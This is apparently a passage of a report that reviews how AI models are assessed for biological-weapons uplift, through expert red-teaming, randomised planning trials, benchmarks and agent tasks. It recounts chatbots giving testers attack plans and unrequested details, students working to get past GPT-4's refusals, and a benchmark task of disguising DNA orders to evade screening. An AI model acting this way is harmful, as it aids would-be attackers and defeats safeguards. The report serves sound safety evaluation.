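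Anthropic's experts had much more time, although their combined hours averaged only about six a week. They began by defining what information would be dangerous, how someone could combine it to do harm, and how accurate and frequent the answers would have to be. They found that the model sometimes produced accurate, detailed, expert-level answers, rarely in most areas they studied and more often in others. Anthropic concluded that a model without safeguards could help an attacker work faster than with the internet alone, though the effect was probably still small. It worried that the risk could become real within two to three years.

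But the same account lists a comparison with a search engine as an experiment still to be run, so the claim about the internet appears to be based on the experts' judgement. The exercise was more convincing as a way to find and fix problems. Anthropic reports that changes in training reduced harmful answers and that filters made it harder to collect several expert-level pieces of information in a row. It added both to its public model.

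### Probing as part of a larger assessment

Developers' later reports combine expert probing with other methods, so its contribution can be hard to see. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (August 2025) described an outside assessment by SecureBio of gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download and modify. SecureBio used benchmarks, long design tasks, challenges for AI agents and manual red-teaming. It found that a version further trained to bring out harmful abilities generally did better than a version of DeepSeek's R1, but was less reliable and thorough than OpenAI's o3. The card reports only this overall result for all the tasks, so a reader can't tell whether the manual red-teaming uncovered anything that the benchmarks had missed.

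When a developer reports the experts' views separately, those views may differ. Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk* says that expert red-teamers reached mixed conclusions about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and that some saw better knowledge of certain aspects of weaponization.

Experts can also grade other people's work instead of questioning the model themselves. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a trial in which novices wrote plans with one of two models and a specialist graded them using a rubric from Nemesys Insights. A fixed rubric makes the judgements easier to compare, but the specialist cannot follow up on a surprising answer.

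### The accounts of April 2026

The public learned much more about these conversations from the testers than from the companies. Scientists who vet or study chatbots shared more than a dozen conversations with The New York Times, which reported on them in *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (29 April 2026). The chatbots' answers, some from publicly available models, covered how to obtain materials, make biological agents more dangerous, use them against people or farming, and avoid detection.

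David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, tested an unreleased chatbot for its developer in the summer of 2025. The chatbot gave him a plan for an attack, including points he had not asked about, and he was so shaken that he went for a walk. A confidentiality agreement prevents him from naming the company. He said the company added some safeguards after his tests, but he thought they were insufficient. Another scientist, who was not named, asked a Google research tool for a laboratory protocol and received 8,000 words. He found errors in the answer but believed it could still have significantly helped someone with bad intentions.

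Anthropic, Google and OpenAI replied that the conversations did not contain enough detail to let someone cause harm. Google said its own biologists had reviewed conversations from an earlier version of Gemini and found the information publicly available and harmless. It also said its newest models would no longer answer the more serious requests. OpenAI said one example did not "meaningfully increase someone's ability to cause real-world harm". Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, said plausible-sounding text is very different from what a person would need to act.

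The reply that the information is already public is weaker than it sounds. In 2023 OpenAI itself named GPT-4's ability to produce "publicly accessible but difficult-to-find information" as a key driver of risk, because it saved people research time and presented the results in a form non-experts could understand.

The reply about missing detail is harder to dismiss, because an attacker needs much more than information. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biology at RAND, makes this point in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026). Outsiders cannot check whether the conversations would have helped with the later steps, because the newspaper withheld the specifics for fear of inspiring an attack.

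The New York Times showed the transcripts to seven specialists in virology and biosecurity. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security called some of the suggested strategies "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, an expert on biological weapons, thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine a plan. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, doubted that an amateur could build a virus, but was concerned about experienced people using AI.

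### How far the results can be trusted

The best argument for open-ended probing is that it can find dangers nobody has listed. Relman learned of a danger because the chatbot's answers went beyond his questions. Kevin Esvelt, the MIT genetic engineer who led the writing of the classroom paper and has advised both Anthropic and OpenAI, says of the companies, "Anything where there isn't an expert warning them, they can't fix". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also says red teams have the advantage of being able to adapt their questions to the system they are testing, but warns that they may still miss important kinds of risk.

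That freedom makes the results depend on who asks the questions. The same report notes that the team's make-up, its instructions, the number of rounds and the model's access to tools can all change the outcome significantly. OpenAI admitted in 2023 that its testers were mostly highly educated or experienced in industry and typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries. It expected this to favour the risks that academics and AI companies already had in mind. Testers may also have their own research or business interests, and early access can give them an advantage over competitors. Ahmad and colleagues point out that the problem may grow as models improve, since fewer people will know enough to judge the answers.

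Published findings also usually omit how many conversations it took to get each alarming one. OpenAI warned that it had picked the examples in its GPT-4 report to illustrate particular concerns. The transcripts from 2026 were also a selection, and Esvelt had been questioning chatbots since at least 2023.

If one conversation in a hundred with a model contains a seriously dangerous answer, a tester who holds 10 independent conversations has about a 10% chance of seeing one (1 − 0.99¹⁰), while a tester who holds 150 has about a 78% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰). The first will probably report that the model seems safe, and the second that the same model is dangerous. Real testers learn from each answer and change their questions, so even a full count of conversations and dangerous answers would not give a simple rate.

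An attacker may not care how often a model gives a dangerous answer, because a determined one can keep asking. A single dangerous answer can therefore be enough to show that the model has an ability, while a set of conversations without one is weak evidence that it doesn't. But the attacker has to recognise the good answer among the bad ones. A specialist can do this from experience, and may also supply the right technical terms, notice an omission and ask a follow-up question to fill the gap. A novice may be unable to do any of this. Joe Torres, a co-author of the laboratory trial with 153 novices, told Hindustan Times that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

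Testing by specialists is a reasonable way to estimate what a trained attacker could do with a model, but a poor way to estimate what a beginner could do. Several of the scientists who reviewed or produced the 2026 transcripts were most worried about skilled users, the group this method is better suited to assess. However, OpenAI's High threshold and Anthropic's CB-1 threshold both concern people with only basic technical training. To apply an expert's findings to those thresholds, a developer has to estimate how much of the success came from the model and how much from the expert, and can't determine this from the transcript of a single conversation.

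## Attack-planning exercises with comparison groups

A planning exercise with a comparison group can separate what the model contributes from what the participants already know. Testers randomly assign participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. Ideally, the experts who score the results don't know who had the model. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, so the difference between their mean scores estimates the uplift from the model.

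Some testers ask participants for a complete attack plan, and judges rate how likely it is to work. This is close to what a real attacker would have to do, including weighing trade-offs between biology and logistics, but two good plans may have little in common, so the scores depend heavily on the judges. Other testers ask separate questions about each stage of an attack and mark the answers against a rubric. This makes the marking more consistent, but participants never have to combine the stages into one plan. Both methods assess only what participants write, and only hands-on trials show whether people could carry out the work.

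Two of these exercises were published in January 2024. Mouton, Lucas and Guest reported one that RAND ran with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, and OpenAI reported its own in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*. Meta briefly described another later that year in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. Anthropic has run several trials, and Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) summarises the one for Claude Opus 4.

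| | RAND | OpenAI | Meta | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 45 researchers in 15 teams of three | 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, working alone | Teams of two | Groups of 8 to 10 contractors |
| Time | Up to 80 hours each over seven weeks | One session of up to five hours | Six hours | Up to two days |
| Written work | A plan for one of four scenarios | Answers to five questions, one per stage | An attack plan | A plan for acquiring a weapon |
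| Model | Two unnamed models with their safeguards | GPT-4, without refusals for the biologists only | Llama 3 with added tools | Claude with safeguards removed |
| Comparison | Internet only | Internet only | Internet only | Internet only |

The results from January 2024 don't show what current models can do, because later models are much more capable than the ones tested. RAND used models available in the summer of 2023, and the standard GPT-4 in OpenAI's study dated from June of that year. Both studies are still worth reading closely because people continue to cite them and later trials have the same design problems.

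### RAND's exercise

RAND wrote four scenarios with different attackers, ranging from a doomsday cult to a private military company. Each scenario had one team with only the internet and two teams that also had a language model, which the report calls LLM A for one team and LLM B for the other. These twelve teams made up the main experiment. RAND added three teams to one scenario to see how much the participants' backgrounds mattered.

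Four experts in biology and four in security scored the plans from 1 (could not work) to 9 (no flaws). They used the Delphi method, in which each judge gave an initial score, the judges with the lowest and highest scores explained their reasons at a meeting, and everyone then scored again. Because an attack fails if either its biology or its operations fail, the final score was the geometric mean of the biological and operational scores, which is the square root of their product. A plan that scored 5 for one and 1 for the other received about 2.2, less than a plan that scored 3 for both.

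The teams with only the internet averaged 3.52, and the teams with a model averaged 3.30. If the models had no effect, a gap at least this large would occur about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). Teams with LLM A scored slightly higher than the internet-only teams and teams with LLM B somewhat lower, but neither difference was significant. No plan scored 7 or higher, the range rated "satisfactory".

The chat logs help explain the result. LLM A refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to ordinary search. LLM B answered more willingly, but its users lost time checking its answers. One LLM B team reported getting the information it needed, but received the lowest score of the twelve. RAND did not test a model without safeguards, so the exercise could not show how much the same models would have helped if they had answered every question.

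Differences between the teams were also large compared with any effect of the models. One internet-only team used the first page of its plan to dispute its assigned scenario. Because there were four internet-only teams, one extra point for that team would have raised the group's average by 0.25, more than the difference RAND measured.

The three additional teams varied even more. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and their plans ranked last and third from last among the fifteen. A team skilled at getting around safeguards scored highest, at 5.24. However, only four judges scored its plan, and it was left out of the group discussion, which had lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average. RAND concluded from the logs that this team's biological score came mainly from careful reading of academic papers, and hardly at all from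 the model. Mouton and colleagues accept that who was on a team probably mattered more than whether it had a model.

### OpenAI's study

Gryphon Scientific also wrote the questions for OpenAI, one for each of five stages that OpenAI calls ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Each question concerned a different agent and process, so that answering all five would not give anyone a complete route to a weapon. Biosecurity specialists marked the answers out of ten for accuracy, completeness and innovation, without knowing which participants had access to GPT-4. OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and how difficult the participants found it.

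Biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy than biologists without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. For completeness, the gains were 0.82 points for biologists and 0.41 for students. Completeness is the weaker evidence because, as OpenAI points out, language models write long, detailed answers, while someone searching the web may find a detail and not write it down. GPT-4 did not save time or lead to more inventive answers. None of the differences was statistically significant under the test OpenAI chose.

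The study cannot show whether experts gain more from a model than students do, because the two groups used different versions of GPT-4. The biologists had a research version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the standard version and spent a good deal of time trying to get past its refusals. About 10% of the students' conversations contained a refusal, compared with about 1% of the biologists'. The biologists' larger gain could have come from their knowledge, the more compliant model, or both. The students were also older and more experienced than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25, and OpenAI declined to draw strong conclusions from comparing the two groups.

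Some participants who had access to GPT-4 never used it. OpenAI counted them in the model group anyway, reasoning that a real attacker may also ignore a useful tool. That is reasonable for measuring the effect of access to a model, but it will tend to understate how much the model helps people who use it.

### How large an effect the studies could detect

A study's statistical power is the chance that it will detect an effect that really exists. Researchers commonly aim for 80% power while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm. With n people in each group and a standard deviation of s, the smallest difference that a study can detect on those terms is roughly

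2.8 × s × √(2/n)

The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. The standard error of the difference, s × √(2/n), measures how much the gap between two group averages would typically vary by chance. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, the usual threshold for significance at the 5% level, and 0.84, the extra margin needed to clear that threshold in 80% of studies.

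OpenAI had 25 people in each group. The square root of 2/25 is about 0.28, so the smallest detectable difference was about 0.79 × s. The table gives this difference for three assumed values of s on the ten-point accuracy scale.

| Assumed standard deviation | Smallest detectable difference with 25 per group | People per group needed to detect 0.88 | People per group needed to detect 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
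| 1.0 point | 0.79 points | about 20 | about 250 |
| 1.5 points | 1.19 points | about 46 | about 565 |
| 2.0 points | 1.58 points | about 81 | about 1,000 |

If individual scores varied by 1.5 points or more, the study was too small to detect a gain of 0.88 reliably, even without correcting for multiple tests. With that much variation, it had almost no chance of detecting a gain of 0.25. OpenAI acknowledges that its sample could reveal only very large effects.

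Recruiting more people is the obvious remedy, but every participant learns something about how to create a biological threat, so OpenAI kept the number as low as it thought the study allowed. It also ran criminal background checks, required confidentiality agreements, supervised the biologists while they worked, and took away their phones. Detecting a slight benefit from GPT-4 with groups of 565 would have meant training more than a thousand students to research biological weapons.

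RAND's exercise had even less statistical power. Mouton and colleagues state that it could have detected a change of about 1.0 point on a nine-point scale, and that detecting 0.22 would take a sample ten times larger. The individual team scores in their report suggest that this is optimistic. The standard error of the difference is about 0.46, so a gap of 1.0 is roughly the smallest that would have been statistically significant. The exercise had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the true difference was at least about 1.4 points. With ten times as many teams and the same spread of scores, a difference of 0.22 would still have a p-value of about 0.12. It would take about sixteen times as many teams to make that difference significant.

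### The dispute over OpenAI's significance test

OpenAI's conclusion also depended on how it corrected for the number of tests it ran. It compared the groups on five measures for each of five tasks, separately for biologists and students, which makes 50 comparisons. Even if GPT-4 had no effect, 50 tests at the 5% level would produce two or three false positives on average. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests. If OpenAI divided by 50, a result had to reach the 0.1% level to count as statistically significant.

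No result was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. According to a footnote, the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if OpenAI had assessed only that measure and so had not made the correction.

Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, argued that the real finding was in the footnote. He said the correction for multiple comparisons is meant for researchers who test many comparisons without a clear hypothesis and report whichever one succeeds. OpenAI knew from the start that it wanted to find out whether people are more accurate with the model, so in his view a single test of total accuracy should have been enough. He thought the company had underreported the risk, though probably not on purpose. He also noted that biologists with GPT-4 were more likely to score 8 out of 10 on each of the five tasks, and compared this to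 tossing five coins and getting five tails, which has a 1 in 32 chance.

Marcus is right about the main question. A test meant to warn of danger should not be designed in a way that misses most real effects, and correcting for 50 comparisons makes them much harder to find. OpenAI itself writes that missing a real danger may be far more harmful than raising a false alarm.

His other arguments are weaker. The five results are not independent, because the same 50 biologists did all five tasks. If the group with GPT-4 happened to contain better researchers, it would probably have done better on every task. He also stresses that four of the 25 biologists with GPT-4 reached 8 out of 10 on the formulation task, compared with one of the 25 without it, and describes the GPT-4 group as four times as likely to succeed. But if five successes fell at random among the 50 biologists, at least four would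 land in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time. Choosing the most striking of several tasks after seeing the results is also what the Bonferroni correction is meant to guard against.

The total-accuracy result has a milder form of the same problem, because nobody had publicly committed to it as the main test beforehand. Marcus recommends repeating the study with more experts and a single test registered in advance. The 2024 data are best read as moderate evidence that a version of GPT-4 without refusals helped biologists find accurate information. OpenAI similarly writes in its discussion that access "may increase experts' ability to access information about biological threats".

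### The trials by Meta and Anthropic

Meta compared teams that had only the internet with teams that also had Llama 3, and found no significant uplift. Its test was more demanding than OpenAI's in one respect, because Meta connected Llama 3 to additional tools. OpenAI had switched off GPT-4's browsing and data analysis for security reasons, and thought that turning them on could have made the model noticeably more useful. Llama 3's abilities matter more than its refusals because anyone can download the model and try to remove its safeguards. A few months earlier, Marcus had written that nobody yet knew whether open models would be more useful to attackers than guarded commercial ones.

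Anthropic's early trials, which Peppin and colleagues reviewed, date from the period of Claude 3. The company has since explained that a quiz cannot show whether a model's knowledge is useful in practice, so it also wanted tests that involve real people, resemble its threat scenarios and compare the model with the internet. It ran several controlled trials in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Because acquisition is only one part of an attack, this task is narrower than RAND's but easier to mark against a fixed list of steps.

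Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, reports one of these trials. The company hired participants through the contracting firms SepalAI and Mercor, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric covering the key steps. Using outside participants and graders is better than having a company grade its own staff. But each group had only 8 to 10 people, so the trial could detect only very large effects. The formula above gives a smallest detectable difference of 1.25 to 1.4 standard deviations, compared with 0.79 in OpenAI's study.

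The Future of Life Institute's July 2025 index recorded no planning trial with people for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI. OpenAI and Meta had both published planning studies in 2024, so the index presumably covered only tests of the companies' recent models. Even so, such trials were evidently not yet a routine part of releasing a model.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter ASL-3 protections. According to Epoch AI, the company called this a precautionary and provisional step, taken because the model's growing knowledge meant the risk could not be ruled out. The decision did not rest on the planning trial alone, since the system card also included other biological tests, such as expert red-teaming and virology tasks. In 2024, RAND and OpenAI had presented the lack of a significant difference in their results as grounds for some reassurance, whereas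 Anthropic treated its inability to rule out a danger as grounds for safeguards. A small and inconclusive trial would therefore point towards release under the earlier reasoning and towards caution under Anthropic's.

Once those protections were in place, the company's tests had a different purpose. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, a supplement for the next model, divides its biological results into tests meant to rule out the next level, ASL-4, and additional automated tests for ASL-3. Neither heading mentions a trial with people. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, summarises its main safety evaluations partly by comparing models, and states that Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already released. Comparing models is inexpensive and exposes no volunteers to dangerous information. But it can show only that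 the new model adds little to the risk from the old one, so any uncertainty about the old model's risk also applies to the new one.

### Why a ratio can mislead

Developers can report uplift as a difference in points or as a ratio of two scores, such as "2.4 times". The largest possible ratio depends on the comparison group's score.

Suppose a developer scores acquisition plans from 0 to 100% and says it will add safeguards if the model provides an uplift of five times, measured as the ratio of the groups' average scores. If the group with only the internet averages 25%, the threshold is impossible to reach, because even perfect plans from everyone with the model would give a ratio of four. The largest possible ratio is 100% divided by the internet-only group's average, so it is 10 when that average is 10% and 2 when it is 50%.

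A threshold of five times can still make sense if it refers to something other than average scores, such as the chance of carrying out a whole attack. If acquisition involves two independent steps, and the scores are the chances of getting each one right, the chance of getting both right without the model is 0.25 × 0.25, or about 6%. If the model raises the score for each step to 60%, the chance of getting both right becomes 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. The average score is then 2.4 times as high, and the chance of completing both steps is almost six times as high. A developer that sets such a threshold has to explain how it calculates the chance of success from the trial scores, because readers will otherwise compare the threshold with the increase in average scores.

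The baseline can also change between trials even if the model group's score does not. If the model group scored 60% in both trials but a better-prepared comparison group scored 40% instead of 25%, the uplift would fall from 2.4 times to 1.5. A reader who saw only the ratios might conclude that the newer model was safer, although the people using it wrote equally good plans. The two groups' average scores are therefore more informative than the ratio alone.

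Small groups make ratios particularly uncertain because the ratio is calculated by dividing by the baseline average. For example, suppose each group has nine people, the baseline group averages 25%, the group using the model averages 60%, and the standard deviation in both is 15 percentage points. The estimated ratio is 2.4, but an approximate 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.6 to 3.7. If the developer's threshold were 3, this trial could not show whether the model was above or below it.

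### "No significant difference" and "no increase in risk"

In a March article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Matthew Walsh (2024) argued that RAND and OpenAI had both overstated what their January 2024 studies showed. He disputed RAND's conclusion that language models "do not increase the risk" of a non-state group attacking with biological weapons. RAND had tested only whether a model helped people write a plan, and OpenAI only whether it helped them find information. He added that statistical significance depends largely on the number of participants, so the same scores from a much larger study might have been significant.

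RAND's data support Walsh's criticism. The team scores give a 95% confidence interval for the models' effect of about −1.2 to +0.8 points, so the models could have made plans distinctly worse or raised the average plan from 3.5 to about 4.3. On RAND's scale, 3 is the top of the "untenable" band and 4 is the bottom of "problematic", so the data do not exclude an improvement from one band towards the next. To support a claim of no increase, RAND would have had to decide in advance how much improvement would matter, then show that the whole interval lay below that amount.

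OpenAI's summary that GPT-4 gives "at most a mild uplift" has a similar weakness. "At most" implies an upper limit, but 0.88 points out of 10 was the central estimate of the gain for biologists. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the 95% interval would run from just above zero to about 1.7, and a gain of 1.7 points is hard to call mild. OpenAI was more careful elsewhere in the report, where it said that the uplift was not large enough to be conclusive and that it did not know what size of effect would be dangerous.

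The RAND report already contained much of Mouton and colleagues' answer to Walsh. They wrote that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk", and that the small sample might explain the lack of statistical significance. But the report also lists among its key findings that planning a biological attack "currently lies beyond" the models' "capability frontier", and RAND's abstract states that the models "did not measurably change the risk". "Measurably" is accurate in a narrow sense, because the exercise could measure only large changes, but few readers of an abstract would take it that way. According to DailyAI, Mouton also told reporters that the failure of current models did not mean future ones would fail, but this warning did not address the doubt about the models he had tested.

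RAND also justified its stronger wording on the grounds that every plan scored badly and the chat logs contained nothing that gave a team a meaningful advantage. The logs are useful evidence because they show what the models supplied, regardless of sample size. The low scores are less useful because the internet-only teams also scored badly. This suggests that planning such an attack is hard with or without a model, or that researchers are poor stand-ins for terrorists. RAND mentions both possibilities.

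The wording became less precise as others repeated it. Peppin and colleagues wrote above their table of studies that every comparison with the internet had found a "non-significant increase" in risk, but in RAND's exercise the teams with models scored slightly lower.

Walsh also objects to how OpenAI scored the tasks. Participants who missed an early step received no credit for later steps in that part of the task, so someone who knew nearly everything could score about the same as someone who knew nothing. OpenAI's defense is that a real attempt would fail at the missing step. The rule suits a test of whether people could succeed unaided, but it doesn't show how close they came, which matters if the next model can supply what was missing. Walsh's criticism that OpenAI used a single threat scenario seems to be a misreading, since the company's five tasks involved five different agents and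 processes.

He also notes that it is hard to decide who should run such studies, because a company that tests its own model has an interest in a reassuring result, while a non-profit may be unable to get the unreleased or unrestricted version that makes the test informative. RAND's exercise illustrates the second problem, because one of its models refused so often that the teams gave up on it.

A later RAND paper by different authors, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, reaches a very different conclusion. It examines three models from 2024 and argues that safety tests place too much weight on tacit knowledge, because models can put such knowledge into words more often than people assume. The evidence comes from historical cases and the authors' own conversations with the models. The paper does not overturn the earlier result, since it concerns newer models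 and relies on expert judgement, whereas Mouton and colleagues had a comparison group. A citation to "RAND" on this subject therefore needs to specify the study and the year of its models.

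## Question sets and automated tasks

Unlike planning exercises, benchmarks need no volunteers. Epoch AI found that they made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's in the latest model cards available in June 2025.

### Writing and marking the questions

SecureBio, which built several of the most widely used biological benchmarks, tries to measure one capability with each. SecureBio researcher Bryce Cai explains in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* that testers can then combine benchmarks to cover a particular route of attack, and change the combination if the threat changes. For the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), virologists wrote questions about problems in laboratory work, and other virologists reviewed them. The designers wanted questions that nobody could answer by searching the internet.

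An invented question about baking, for example, might give the model the recipe for a loaf that failed to rise and five statements about the cause. Two are correct: the yeast was old, and the water was too hot. In a multiple-response version, the model must select both and reject the other three. In a single-answer version, the model must pick the only correct option.

Reflection used exact-match marking for VCT and two similar tests, which means that a model receives credit only for selecting every correct statement and no incorrect one:

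Accuracy = (questions with exactly the right selection) / (all questions)

A model that identifies the yeast but not the water as a cause scores zero for that question. A random guess is also right only one time in 31 in the multiple-response version, compared with one time in five in the single-answer version, because there are 2⁵ − 1 ways to select at least one of five statements.

To mark written answers in a test called World-Class Biology, Reflection had three language models compare each answer with a rubric written by experts, and accepted the majority verdict. If a task produces code or a data file, a program can check the output. *ABC-Bench* recommends this over human or model graders because the results are easier to reproduce. But automatic marking can fail for trivial reasons. Some models Reflection tested copied a dollar sign from the answer template, which made the software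 treat a clear answer as missing. Without a correction, those models would have seemed less knowledgeable than they were.

Designers also have to keep the answers out of the models' training data, since a model that has seen them can recite them. They may leave some questions unpublished, or add a canary string, a unique piece of text that helps developers find the test in the data and remove it.

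Testers usually interpret a model's score by comparing it with the scores of human experts. For VCT, virologists with internet access answered questions in their own sub-areas and averaged 22.1%. SecureBio also matched questions to people's specialities for two other tests. This matching favours the experts, since the model has to answer every question. The experts' average is low partly because an answer is marked correct only if every statement in the question is judged correctly. Someone who judges each of five statements correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, will get all five right on only 33% of questions (0.8⁵).

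A model that beats this average answers written questions across many specialities better than a typical specialist answers them in one. That does not make it a better virologist, because a virologist with a failed experiment can examine the sample, run another test or ask a colleague, and the benchmark allows none of these.

### The main question sets

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), LAB-Bench and VCT were the most common public benchmarks in the model cards that Epoch AI examined. SecureBio has since added others, including the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) and the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT). The scores for the last four tests in the table come from Reflection's comparison of 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download.

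| Test | What it covers | Size and format | Expert reference | Recent scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | Hazardous textbook knowledge | 1,273 biology and 408 chemistry questions, multiple choice | Leading models are above it | Largely saturated by June 2025 |
| LAB-Bench | General research skills | Several sections, multiple choice | Leading models are above it on most sections | Largely saturated by June 2025 |
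| VCT | Troubleshooting in virology laboratories | 322 questions in 2025 and 279 in the 2026 version, multiple response, many with images | 22.1% in 2025; 21.1% on the 107 text-only questions of 2026 | Up to 56.4% on the text-only questions |
| HPCT | Laboratory work with human pathogens | 100 text-only questions, multiple response | 31% | 48.3% to 61% |
| MBCT | Routine molecular biology | 200 text-only questions, multiple response | 33% | 43.2% to 59.3% |
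| World-Class Biology | Research problems that need rare expertise | 96 text-only questions, written answers | 14% | Up to 47.9% |

Epoch AI considers VCT much more informative about biological risk than WMDP or LAB-Bench. Many WMDP questions resemble a science quiz, possibly because the designers mainly wanted to help researchers make models "unlearn" hazardous knowledge. LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, is closer to real work but does not target dangerous skills. In its ProtocolQA section, the model must find errors that FutureHouse inserted into published laboratory procedures. Epoch AI objects that these errors may not resemble the ones people make, and that an attacker could look up the correct procedure.

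VCT tests knowledge that is harder to look up, but even fairly ordinary models now match its expert average. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes a model that roughly matched the experts on VCT's text-only questions and on HPCT, though it did no better than other open models on either. For commercial models, TakeOverBench's public tracker, *Biological weapons development*, lists VCT scores of 44% for OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) and 48% for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). SecureBio later assessed a developer's unreleased model and found that it scored higher on VCT than any other model SecureBio had tested. These figures aren't directly comparable with Reflection's, because Reflection used the 2026 questions and left out those with images.

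Small differences in rank mean little on tests of this size. Reflection's own model, Beam, came first on HPCT with 61% and eighth on MBCT with 48.5%. Only one percentage point, or one question in a hundred, separated the top five models on HPCT, while the standard error of a 60% score on 100 questions is about five points. Reflection ran each test three times, which reduces the effect of chance in a model's answers but not in the choice of questions.

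Developers also use private question sets. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) lists those in three model reports from spring 2025. OpenAI's report on o3 covered long-form questions on biological risk and a test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, both made with Gryphon Scientific. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 covered SecureBio's virology tasks and creative biology test, and Deloitte's questions on biological weapons.

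Private question sets can be closer to the threat than published sets can safely be, and their answers are less likely to leak. But it is hard for readers to tell what the scores mean. Reed and colleagues could not tell from Anthropic's description whether Deloitte's 33 questions tested recall of facts or the ability to reason and plan. With so few questions, each one counts for three percentage points, and a score near 50% has a standard error of almost nine points.

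### The same test in two formats

When SecureBio tested o3 and its predecessor, o1, on VCT, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI's report on o3 gave both models 59%, so a reader could reasonably have concluded that o3 was no better at virology troubleshooting.

OpenAI used a single-answer version, while SecureBio used the multiple-response version it recommends. SecureBio published that recommendation after OpenAI's report.

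| | o1 | o3 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer (OpenAI) | 59% | 59% | 0 points |
| Multiple response (SecureBio) | 35% | 44% | 9 points |

In the baking question, suppose both models know that old yeast can stop a loaf from rising, but only o3 knows about the hot water. If the single-answer version offers the yeast as its correct option, both models get the question right. In the multiple-response version, o3 gets it right and o1 gets it wrong. The single-answer version tests whether a model can recognise one correct explanation, so knowing the others doesn't affect its score.

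The multiple-response format also magnifies small differences. If every question had five statements and a model judged each one independently, o1's 35% would correspond to judging about 81% of statements correctly (0.81⁵ ≈ 0.35), and o3's 44% to about 85% (0.85⁵ ≈ 0.44). A four-point improvement on individual statements would then become a nine-point improvement on whole questions. Real questions vary in length and the judgements are not independent, but the direction of the effect is the same. The nine-point gap is good evidence that o3 improved, but not that it knew nine percentage points more virology.

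Reed and colleagues suggest that 59% might have been the saturation point of the easier version. A test can stop distinguishing models well below 100% if the remaining questions are flawed or beyond both models. Chance could also explain the identical scores. With roughly 320 questions, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two scores of 59% is about ±7.6 points, if the scores are treated as independent, so there could have been a real improvement of several points even in the single-answer format.

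Part of the discrepancy may be due to the questions, because OpenAI used an early variant of VCT with a slightly different set. But the two sets overlapped heavily, and the formats differ so much that format is the most likely explanation for most of the discrepancy.

The choice of format also changes how far a model appears to outperform people. Experts averaged 22.1% on the multiple-response version, where o3 leads them by 22 points. Comparing that average with OpenAI's 59%, which comes from the single-answer version, would give a lead of 37 points, but the experts never took that version and would presumably have scored higher on it.

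### Models working as agents

A language model becomes an agent when it can run programs, search the web and use the results to decide what to do next. Testers can then give it a whole task instead of a question. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *2025 in Review*, describe such tests as part of SecureBio's effort to assess more than a model's knowledge of biology.

*ABC-Bench*, which SecureBio presented at a machine learning conference in 2026, tests agents on three tasks: designing DNA fragments that fit together, writing code for a laboratory robot, and disguising a DNA order to get past the screening that suppliers use to catch dangerous sequences. SecureBio tested eight models ten times on each task. It also recruited biologists with a doctorate or equivalent experience and at least two years of Python programming, and gave them up to five hours per task. The scores in the table are averages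 on a scale from 0 to 1, with partial credit for each requirement met.

| Task | Experts' average | Models' averages | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA fragment design | 0.33 (12 people) | 0.70 to 1.00 | Three Claude models refused more than half the time |
| Laboratory robot | 0.20 (9 people) | 0.51 to 1.00 | Only GPT-5.4 refused at all |
| Screening evasion | 0.22 (13 people) | 0.39 to 0.78 for the four models with usable results | Three models refused every time, and a fourth over 90% of the time |

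SecureBio left refusals out of the scores, so the scores reflect only how the models performed when they didn't refuse. The paper's abstract overstates one result by claiming that all eight models beat the median expert on all three tasks. On the screening task, the results support this for only four of them.

Some of the models' lead over experts is also probably a lead in programming. SecureBio acknowledges that biologists would normally do two of the tasks with specialised design software or by hand, but the test required them to write code, and several lost marks through programming errors. Models did worst, relative to a perfect score, on the screening task, which had no published method to follow.

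Reflection used two of these tasks but marked fragment design more strictly, giving credit only if an attempt met every requirement. Beam succeeded in 82.1% of completed attempts, and three other models succeeded every time. These results can't be compared with the partial-credit scores in the table, because a model that met three of four equally weighted requirements on every attempt would score 0.75 under SecureBio's rule and zero under Reflection's. On the screening task, Beam averaged 27.9%, but its best of three attempts averaged 51.6%, so a single attempt would have made it look much less capable than it sometimes was.

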